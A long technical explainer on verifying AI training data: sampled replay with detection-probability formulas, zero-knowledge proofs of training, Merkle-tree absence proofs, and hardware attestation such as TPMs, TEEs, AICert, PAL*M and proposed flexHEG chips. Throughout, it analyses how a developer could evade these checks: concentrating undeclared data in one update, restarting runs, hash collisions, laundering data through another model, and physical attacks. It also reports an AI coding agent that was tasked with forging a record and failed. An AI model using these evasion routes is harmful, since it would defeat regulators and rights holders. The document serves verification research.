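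The method in the second row lets an outsider check whether a passage was in the data without seeing the dataset. The program stores a hash of every token sequence of a fixed length, at every position in the batch, and the outsider hashes the passage in the same way and searches the record. This resembles the membership access that Shen and colleagues found in no disclosure law, and unlike a developer's yes or no, the answers are tied to the real training run. The method also improves on hashing whole files, since a stripped byline or a moved comma affects only the sequences that include the change. A thorough paraphrase or a translation would still produce no match, so a claim that a text was excluded covers its wording and not its substance.

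The third row covers most leading commercial models. Their developers keep the weights private, so customers cannot confirm that the model answering their questions is the one in the record. A regulator with access to the weights could check this for the public.

The verifier also needs the model's starting weights and has to judge whether undeclared data could have influenced them. This is easy when training starts from random weights. For a fine-tuned model, the record covers only the fine-tuning, so it does not show any undeclared data used to train the base model.

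All of this assumes that the developer cannot forge the protected program's behaviour, copy its code into another program, or modify it without breaking the record. But the developer owns the machine the program runs on and controls its memory and storage. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to make its secret keys hard to extract. Their formal proof assumes a stronger safeguard based on cryptographic proofs of computation, which would be slower. The obfuscated version has not had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record, and it failed after eight hours. This is mildly reassuring for a research leaderboard, but a government or company with a lot at stake could spend far longer trying. Hardware that signs a record of training relies on keys built into a chip, which would be harder to extract.

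### How much a 1% replay catches

Suppose a developer falsifies k updates and the program replays each update with probability p. If replay always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the program replays 1% of the updates (p = 1%) and one update is false (k = 1), the chance of catching it is 1%. With 300 false updates, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and with about 460 it is 99%. If the program replayed 10% of the updates, 30 false ones would be enough for a 96% chance, but the replay would take more computing.

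The chance of detection therefore depends on how many updates contain undeclared data, and hardly at all on how much each contains. With batches as large as those in the GPT-2 experiment, a developer could put about five books into a single update and escape detection 99% of the time. If it spread 300 short documents over 300 updates, the program would detect this 95% of the time. Liu and Sharma's experiments scattered the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. However, a single update has little effect on a large model. The method is more reliable for a verifier looking for a whole collection of pirated books than for an author looking for one novel.

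Liu and Sharma's proven bound is much weaker than this formula in the worst case. When the program replays an update, it compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state, and a single weight chosen at random. A change to the weights that leaves both the fingerprint and the optimizer state intact would show up only if the program happened to pick an altered weight. The bound on the chance that one such update escapes is approximately

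1 − p × (g / n)

where n is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number of weights that a developer must alter to leave the fingerprint unchanged. Suppose the fingerprint keeps 20 numbers for each row of a weight matrix, so that g is 21, and the model has 2 billion weights. The guaranteed chance of catching one false update is then about 1 in 10 billion. For 300 of them, it is about 3 in 100 million.

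The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing against a change of this kind, and the 95% applies to more ordinary cheating. Training on undeclared data normally alters the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the paper's bound for k updates then agrees with the simple formula. Liu and Sharma also tried to construct changes that would evade the fingerprint of a model with 100 million weights. The fingerprint still detected the altered models, and changes that came closer to evading it could affect the model's behaviour less without damaging the rest of what it had learned. This suggests that the worst case is hard to reach in practice, but the evidence comes from the system's designers and covers only one small model.

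The calculation also holds only if the developer gets one attempt. A developer that could restart a run whenever the program selected a false update would eventually pass the check. Liu and Sharma therefore give each run a unique number and treat an abandoned run as a failure. But large runs also stop for innocent reasons, such as a broken processor, so a regulator would need a rule for resuming them that did not give a cheating developer another attempt.

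Replaying an update on the same machine, moments after the original, avoids most of the trouble with rounding. In a short test, Liu and Sharma found that repeating their training on the same hardware reproduced every bit of the result. The program can therefore use a much tighter tolerance than a verifier who replays on different chips a year later. A later verifier needs either the original type of chip and version of software or a measured estimate of the noise between the two systems.

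### Who gets to see the data

A conventional replay requires the developer to give the verifier its training data, weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep them confidential. That may be reasonable if the verifier is a court-appointed expert, but much less so if it is a rival government. The data may also contain personal records or licensed text that the developer has no right to share.

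Under Jia and colleagues' option of releasing data only on request, the verifier sees more of the dataset the more passes the developer made over it. If the verifier repeats a random 1% of each pass, it sees 1% of the dataset when the developer made one pass, but about 87% when the developer made 200, as in the experiments with image classifiers. Language-model developers usually make only one pass or a few over their pretraining data, so this option suits them better.

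Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could receive only hashes of the data and weights, while the developer supplies the files themselves only on a secure computer cluster during verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for agreements between states. They propose small clusters that both sides can inspect and physically guard, so that neither can steal what the other loads onto them. They say that such clusters still need to be built, and that researchers have yet to develop tests for forged records in this setting, meaning code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

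Training Witnesses needs much less disclosure, because the replay happens on the developer's machine and outsiders receive only the record. However, anyone with the record can use the search function to test guesses about the data, just as they can with a bare hash, so a competitor could learn whether a developer had used a particular public dataset. A developer that considers its choice of sources a trade secret, as xAI does, might object. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reveal only the answer to an agreed question, but for training they are far slower than replay.

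## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

A verifier who replays part of a training run has to see the data, or else trust a program on the developer's own machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid both. The developer publishes a short proof that a particular set of weights came from running a stated training program on a particular dataset. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals neither the weights nor the dataset. Researchers have done this for small models, but not for the full training of a large language model.

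### Turning a training step into a proof

The developer first commits to its data and weights. It hashes every document, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one, the root, commits the developer to the whole dataset. To show later that a document is in the tree, the developer supplies the hashes along the path from the document to the root, about 30 for a dataset of a billion documents.

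Next, software rewrites the arithmetic of training as equations, called constraints. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x. The weight is 3, the input is 2, the right answer y is 4 and the learning rate is 1/4. One update then takes four constraints.

| Step | Constraint | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = w × x | 6 = 3 × 2 |
| Error | e = p − y | 2 = 6 − 4 |
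| Gradient | g = e × x | 4 = 2 × 2 |
| New weight | 4w′ = 4w − g | 8 = 12 − 4 |

The new weight is 2, which gives the right answer. The developer keeps all these numbers secret. It proves that it knows numbers that satisfy the four constraints, that x and y come from the committed dataset, and that w and w′ are the committed weights before and after the update.

A real model needs far too many constraints to prove one by one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two shortcuts that most large systems use. The first, sumcheck, verifies the long sums produced by matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the number of terms left to check halves, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The second, a lookup, handles functions that go beyond adding and multiplying. The developer proves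 that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) instead uses a special proof for one such function, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The last step, folding, combines the proofs for individual updates into one short proof of the whole run. After the first update, each proof also covers the checking of the previous one. As in Training Witnesses, each update has to start from the weights that the previous one ended with, so undeclared training between two updates would cause a mismatch. A folded proof could therefore show that the list of data used in a run is complete.

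### Soundness and zero knowledge

Soundness means that a developer who makes a false statement has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the soundness of its protocol at about 127 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1 in 10^38. By comparison, a program that replays 1% of updates misses a single false one 99% of the time.

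Soundness guarantees only that the constraints in the code hold, and programmers can leave out a necessary one. Xia and colleagues benchmarked a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model's outputs were computed correctly. Its code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after a tester altered the weights. A verifier therefore has to audit the proof software as well as run it.

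Zero knowledge protects the developer because the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the secret numbers. But the statement itself can reveal a lot. Balan and colleagues point out that the training program is usually part of the public statement, so these proofs do not hide a training method that the developer considers a trade secret.

### What proving has cost so far

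*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presented the first practical proofs of training, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system for image classifiers that does not require the developer to fix the number of updates in advance. *zkDL* also handles image classifiers, with up to tens of millions of weights, and combines the proofs for different layers and updates so that they need not follow the order of training.

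*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties the proof to a data policy. The developer commits to a manifest that lists its data sources, their licences, the processing steps, and quotas for each pass over the data. If the policy limits one source to 10% of the examples, the proof includes a counter, and a run that exceeds the limit cannot produce a valid proof. The developer can also hide which examples it picked for each batch.

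| System | What it trains | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Close to an hour of preparation, then under 10 minutes, for the whole run | About 30 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights | About 15 minutes per update | 0.13 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | A small add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per update | Under 0.2 seconds |

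In all three, checking a proof takes little computing, and most of the work falls to the developer, who has to generate the proof. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained to test their replay protocol took 18,000 updates. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, which has a twelfth as many weights as that GPT-2. At that rate, proving 18,000 updates of VGG-11 would take about 188 days. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 40,000 times as many weights as VGG-11. A developer could shorten the wait by proving different updates on different machines, but the total amount of computing would be the same.

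Akgül and colleagues' figures look much better partly because their proof covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of extra weights. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so it is unclear how the time would grow with model size. The proof also uses simplified arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

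Xia and colleagues measured proving time themselves, using another LoRA system, VeriLoRA. One update of a 7-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds to prove, about 11,000 times as long as the update itself. At that rate, 1,000 updates that train in about 23 seconds would take about 70 hours to prove on a single processor. That delay might be acceptable for a hospital that has to show which records it used to adapt a public model.

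The slowdown reportedly has several causes. AI chips are built for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, whereas proofs use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits that wrap around at a large prime, the way hours wrap around at 12. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For the 7-billion-weight model, these values add up to about 2.9 terabytes per update. One processor could handle them only because the software works on one layer at a time. A 13-billion-weight model needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on one card.

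Faster hardware will help less than the published speed-ups suggest. Xia and colleagues found that the slowest part of proving changed with the proof system and the length of the text, so speeding up one part often leaves another as the bottleneck. When they made four improvements to zkLLM in turn, the proving time fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* is much faster than the other systems. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took under half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations on made-up inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

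The protocol is fast because it leaves out the training. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on a text.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor then picks the test texts, up to 512 tokens in the benchmarks, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.

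The proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took a hundred updates or a million, but it does not show how the developer arrived at the weights. Two developers, one using licensed data and the other pirated books, could both prove a good score on a medical exam. Liang and colleagues state that the certificate is not a broader guarantee of a model's provenance.

Such a proof could still help indirectly with claims about data. The rank test for planted markers needs the model's loss, which most commercial chatbots do not show. With the proof, a newspaper could get a loss it can trust for each string without seeing the weights. The developer would learn the strings only after committing to the model, so it could not remove the marker's effect from that version, though it could filter the strings out of its next dataset. For a document with no marker, Liang and colleagues suggest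 treating a low loss as a sign of memorisation, but proving that the loss is correct would not prevent false accusations.

### Proving only a sample of the run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs could work for the largest models within about three years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues had estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this estimate for existing methods, and propose proving only randomly chosen fragments of the run.

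In this design, the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and training program before the run. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update, and publish the hashes in a chain. The auditor installs devices that hash the traffic between the machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened. The auditor has also committed to a secret random number, which it reveals only once the chain is final. That number determines which updates, layers and individual values to check. The developer reruns the selected pieces and proves that they match the published hashes. The proofs would cover the chips' own 16-bit arithmetic, whereas earlier systems covered a whole-number approximation of it.

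For a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated extra cost to the developer is 2% to 10%. Most of that comes from forcing the chips to give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a mixture of 10,610 checks, only ten of which cover a full update. Proving a full update would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. Proving every update in a run of 100,000 would take about 80 years on those processors and cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

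The proposal therefore gives a statistical guarantee about undeclared data, much as partial replay does. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the chance that Q random checks of the training inputs catch it at

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer trains on twice the data it declared (α = 2), an auditor has a 99% chance of catching it with seven checks. For the same chance, the auditor needs 49 checks if the developer used 10% extra data, and about 4,600 if it used 0.1% extra. These figures assume that the undeclared data is spread over many updates. If the developer put all of it into one of 100,000 updates and the auditor checked 1,000, the chance of catching it would be about 1%. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the data private during such a check, but it doesn't increase the number of updates checked.

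Nobody has built the system, and most of its figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and say the riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, in the chips' own arithmetic for a model with at least a million weights. If this turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also expect a run of this size to suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, which look just like small acts of tampering. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and many current models rely on both.

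Xia and colleagues' analysis, published in November, doesn't refute the proposal, because it measured the overhead of proving whole computations with existing systems. It also recommends committing during training and proving selected parts later. But it cites a result that makes the proposal's overhead estimate look optimistic. A fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values and later rechecks samples in protected hardware slowed training by 11% to 36%. That system works differently from the proposed one, but it has been run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes rechecking samples by rerunning them on isolated computers, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B, if and when they mature". Starting with rechecking seems right for a government that needs a method before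 2029.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if proving took no compute and every update of a training run had a proof, the verifier would know only that a certain program turned certain files into certain weights, not what the files were. A developer could commit to a folder labelled "licensed essays" that holds pirated novels, train on it, and produce a valid proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about verified computing generally, which can guarantee that a program fetched a weather report from a named website but not that the report is right.

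Cryptography alone cannot establish whether a publisher granted a licence, because that is a fact about the outside world. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study computations that depend on outside sources, such as the web or a person's judgement. They show, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, however long the prover and verifier run their computers. But if the source signs each answer, a zero-knowledge method can cover all of them. A photo agency could sign the hash of every picture it licensed, and a developer could then prove that every picture in its dataset has a valid signature, without revealing which pictures it bought. The verifier would still have to trust the agency, as with a signed manifest.

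A proof also covers only the run it describes, so, as with replay, it doesn't show what data shaped the starting weights. The developer could prove that it generated the starting weights from a public random number, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among the later upgrades to their design.

Even if a model is trained from random weights, forbidden data can influence it through another model's outputs. Suppose a developer secretly trains model A on a forbidden collection of medical records, asks it to write 50,000 textbook pages, and trains model B on those pages from random weights. Every statement in the proof for model B is true, and the committed dataset contains the pages but not the records. To catch this, a verifier would need to know where the pages came from, which might mean checking the run that produced model A and every other run on the developer's machines.

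### Proving that a document is absent

A developer that has committed to a dataset can prove that a particular document is not in it. It hashes every document, sorts the hashes, and builds the Merkle tree over the sorted list. If a document is absent, its hash falls between two neighbours on the list. The developer shows the two neighbours and their paths to the root, and the verifier confirms that the two hashes are adjacent and that the document's hash lies between them. For a billion documents, the two paths take up about two kilobytes.

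The verifier also needs proof that the whole list is sorted, since a dishonest developer could otherwise put the forbidden document's hash at the end, where the check would miss it. A second proof must show that the training run used the listed documents and no other data, which is the computationally intensive proof of training already described. Revealing the neighbours' hashes would let the verifier test guesses about other documents, so a zero-knowledge version hides them and proves only that a suitable pair exists.

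Take a dataset with three one-word documents, "Hello", "world" and "test". These are the first eight characters of their SHA-256 hashes, in order:

| Position | Hash | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185f8db3 | Hello |
| 2 | 486ea462 | world |
| 3 | 9f86d081 | test |

A rights holder asks whether the developer trained on "hello". Its hash begins 2cf24dba, which falls between positions 1 and 2, so the developer can correctly prove that "hello" is absent, even though the first document is the same word with a capital letter. The developer can do the same for any other near-copy that a hash search would miss. Soundness does not help here, because the developer has proved a true statement that doesn't answer the rights holder's question.

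The verifier could ask for proof of a broader statement. Hashing every short sequence of tokens, as Training Witnesses does, would catch copies with small edits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier, a program that flags forbidden material, flags less than a stated share of the dataset. To save computing, the proof would cover a random sample. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 randomly chosen documents, the verifier could be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be nearly a million.

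Running the classifier on everything would remove the sampling error but require much more computation. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, the lowest time for proving a language model's output is about 0.02 seconds per token, a figure from a company's blog post. If the classifier were a similar language model, proving its results on the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would occupy 16,000 processors for about seven months. A simpler classifier would take less computation but would probably miss more paraphrases. Either way, the proof would show only that the classifier had flagged nothing.

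For some datasets, a developer can avoid the problem by proving that every record it used is in an approved set, instead of proving that it used no forbidden records. A bank, for example, could publish a commitment to the loan records it has approved for training. An altered copy of a forbidden record would fail because its hash is not on the approved list. This works for a bank with a few million records of its own. For a model trained on a web crawl, somebody would first have to approve billions of pages, and might mistakenly approve a page that paraphrased a forbidden book.

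## Hardware that signs a record of training

A processor with a built-in signing key can sign a statement about a whole training run in about a second, whereas zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for large runs. The verifier has to trust the processor's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine, because this statement, called an attestation, is not a mathematical proof. The signed record can cover every file the training software reads, so a single undeclared book would change the hash in the record. Replaying 1% of the training updates would usually miss that book.

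### AICert, step by step

AICert is an open-source tool that produces signed records of fine-tuning runs. The startup Mithril Security built it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept. A year earlier, Mithril had altered an open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

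The tool uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a type of security chip found in most servers. A TPM has a signing key that ordinary software cannot read and a set of registers that store hashes. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only add an item to what is already there:

new value = H(old value ∘ hash of the item)

where H is a hash function and ∘ means joining two values end to end. A different item, or the same items in a different order, gives a different final value.

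Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's code describe the procedure:

1. The developer writes a configuration file that names a base model and a dataset, and fixes the version of each with a hash.
2. AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a standard system image. The TPM records a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the operating system. Engineers call this a measured boot.
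3. AICert downloads the base model and the data, hashes them, and adds the hashes to register 14.
4. The training software runs in a container with no outside connection, so it can use only the files that AICert has already collected.
5. AICert hashes the finished weights and adds the result to register 8.
6. The TPM signs a list of all the register values, called a quote, and AICert returns it to the developer as a certificate.

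A buyer or regulator then runs a command to verify that the quote comes from a genuine TPM and that the start-up registers match the known values for AICert's system image. This would expose a developer who had changed the system. For example, the firewall rules are part of the image, so changing them to allow a network connection would change register 4.

The command cannot check whether the hashes of the data and the weights are right, because they differ from run to run. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare these hashes by hand. A regulator would hash the declared dataset and the model it had received, and look for both results in the certificate. Some of these comparisons use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. A developer with such a pair could in principle show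 the regulator one file and train on the other.

If everything matches and the training code contains no hidden data, the verifier has a complete list of what went into the fine-tuning run. However, as with Training Witnesses, the record does not cover the data used to train the base model. In AICert's sample configuration, the base model is TinyLlama, a small open model.

In *AICert v1.0*, Millet claims that the tool lets companies prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or non-consensual personal data. According to Mithril Security's technical documentation, however, AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and users have to verify the data's contents separately. The documentation is right, for the same reason that a zero-knowledge proof cannot show what the committed files are.

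AICert is still a prototype. It works only on Azure and only with data publicly available online, and nobody outside the project had audited it when Aguirre and Millet described it. The project's code page, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), warns against using it in production, and a May 2025 copy of the page shows no new code since June 2024. A newer platform, *AIBoMGen* (2026), also produces a verifiable list of a model's ingredients during training.

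### Protected memory and the signing key

A TPM records which software started, but it does not protect the data while the software runs. Someone with control of the machine could change the data in memory after AICert hashes the files. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that prevents this by isolating a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software.

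The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that other software never has, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. It also hashes the program at load time. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as the application asking the chip to "measure me".

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that hash. Intel's version, TDX, works roughly as follows. The verifier sends a random number. The protected program combines it with the hashes of its inputs and outputs and passes the result to the processor, which adds the program's own hash and an authentication code. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the authentication code and produces a signed quote, using a key that never leaves the enclave. The verifier uses Intel's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine processor.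 The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old quote.

Most training takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to include them. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips have a confidential-computing mode in which the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed.

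### Attesting a dataset that does not fit in memory

Pretraining datasets are usually too large for protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that the developer controls. The developer could let the protected program hash one version of the dataset and then swap in another before training. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record as the program reads it from the disk.

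Training software usually reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a number, and multiplies the numbers:

M = h(d₁ ∘ 1) × h(d₂ ∘ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∘ n) mod q

where d₁ to dₙ are the records, h is a function that turns a record into a number, and q is a large prime. Suppose that q is 11 and three records give 5, 7 and 3. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 11, whatever the order of multiplication. If the developer replaces the third record with one that gives 4, the remainder is 8. In practice q has 2,048 bits, so finding a substitute with the same result should be infeasible.

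PAL\*M can also attest that a cleaned dataset came from running a stated program on a stated raw dataset. This covers part of the processing stage that Balan and colleagues said current systems could not fully verify. Because PAL\*M can attest that an answer came from a particular model, a customer could combine that attestation with the training record to check that the chat model they are using is the one the record describes. Training Witnesses could not show this.

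Each type of attestation adds a different amount of time. The table compares runs with and without PAL\*M's measurements, all on the same protected machine.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a GPT-2 model, dataset in protected memory | 401.6 minutes | 401.7 minutes | About 0.01% |
| The same, dataset on disk | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 6% |
| Computing statistics about the dataset, on disk | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 74% |
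| Answering 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task. This adds little time to training, which took 43 milliseconds per record, but a lot to a simple word count. A developer needs to attest a dataset's statistics only once and can reuse the result for each model trained on that dataset.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) adapts attestation to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. It uses protected hardware to support claims about the data each organisation used and how it cleaned that data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) adapts attestation to GPUs with no confidential mode by having a trusted main processor hold the model and recompute a random selection of the GPU's work. Like partial replay, this gives only a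 statistical guarantee.

An ordinary attestation also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker can later exploit a bug in approved software to change its behaviour without changing the attestation. Their system, EVOLVE, sends the program's memory writes through a monitor, which marks the record if code outside the requested operation tries to change the output. It made requests to two small classifiers take 1.07 and 2.13 times as long on average. The tests covered answers from finished models, so the slowdown for training could be quite different.

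### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

PAL\*M's figures leave out the overhead of confidential computing itself, which depends mainly on communication. When several GPUs train one model, they must combine their results at every update. In confidential mode, the sender encrypts each message and the receiver decrypts and checks it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that using trusted execution environments (TEEs) made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. Sending fewer, larger messages greatly reduced the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured much smaller slowdowns on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

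| Training job | GPUs | Time compared with ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, default settings (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | 41.6 times |
| GPT-2 XL, larger messages (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | 3.03 times |
| Model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 | 1.13 times |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 | 1.24 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 | 1.11 times |

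The two studies used different models and software, so newer hardware may explain only part of the improvement. Still, a slowdown of 11% to 13% is small enough that a regulator could reasonably ask developers to accept it. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet fast enough for that.

All of these tests ran on a single server, and the largest training runs use thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, but they explain that these are harder because confidential mode blocks the usual direct route from a GPU to the network, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. A new standard called TDISP may eventually restore the direct route, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave proofs of training across many machines to future work, because a verifier would have to combine records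 from every machine and deal with any compromised machines.

### Chips that issue receipts

Cloud customers use confidential computing mainly to protect their data from the company that owns the machines. In training verification, the developer making the claim may own the machines. It would then have unlimited time to tamper with the hardware, as well as a reason to falsify the record.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for AI chips that could be trusted in this situation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to a chip. The first is a small "guarantee processor", which has a published design and handles all data entering and leaving the AI chip. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure would erase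 the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts recording which data the chip processed and how. Each receipt would accompany the result it describes, and later receipts would build on it. If three chips contributed to one set of weights, their receipts could be merged into one that showed only the total amount of computing, or only that the total was below an agreed limit.

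If receipts included a count of the data used, a developer could prove that it had stayed below a limit without disclosing the exact amount. If they included hashes, it could later show an auditor which files it had used. To prove that it had not used a certain type of data, a developer could show that every file came from a known, audited dataset. Petrie and colleagues call this approach "naive". As with a list of approved records in a zero-knowledge proof, the drawback is that a whole web crawl would be hard to audit.

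Nobody has yet built a complete flexHEG, but some of the parts exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviews what engineers could adapt.

| Part | What exists | What would have to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | AICert, similar software from the company EQTY Lab, and Nvidia's confidential mode | Records that cover thousands of chips, and automatic checks that keep the details private |
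| Guarantee processor | Open designs for security chips, and programmable network cards that already see the traffic between servers | A processor that sees all the data and is fast enough to check the AI chip's work |
| Enclosure | Four small security devices with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140 | An enclosure that fits an AI chip and copes with its heat |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace older chips in leading-edge AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker starts work on them. If a maker started now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers, such as a modified network card, could be faster but might be easier to bypass. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that software alone cannot provide enough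 security. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that the literature treats new hardware as robust but slow to arrive.

### Who the verifier has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it, because anyone who obtained a valid signing key could attest to a training run that never took place. AICert uses a virtual TPM that Microsoft provides as part of its cloud service, and Mithril lists the cloud provider as a trusted party. With a TEE, the verifier relies on Intel, AMD or Nvidia to certify only genuine chips and to keep its own keys safe. A court in California might accept these companies' certificates, but a Chinese regulator would probably be reluctant to rely on them, just as an American regulator would be with Huawei's.

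The flexHEG designers propose making the guarantee processor's design public, so that inspectors from any country can scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with it. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each, and accepting the majority result. Both measures would help with the guarantee processor, but they would not make a proprietary AI chip easier to inspect.

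Physical access is a more immediate problem. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that undermined some of the attestation guarantees of Intel's and AMD's server processors. Petrie and Aarne had already warned that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering. PAL\*M and EVOLVE are also not designed to defend against physical attacks.

Petrie and Aarne reply that existing TEEs may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For verification between rival states, they would add tamper-evident seals, cameras, other sensors and intelligence work until better hardware is available. Allen and colleagues describe another approach, in which the attestation also shows that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data centre. The verifier must then also trust the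 data centre's staff. That seems reasonable if the developer rents its chips from a large cloud company, but much less so if it owns the data centre.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed hash reveals no more about a file's contents or licence than an unsigned one. Mithril leaves inspecting the data to others, but a TEE could do some of the inspection without disclosing the data. Developers can add measuring programs to PAL\*M, and such a program could compare every record with a publisher's list of books, or run a classifier over the whole dataset, and sign the result. This should require far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof of the same check, but it would miss the same things.

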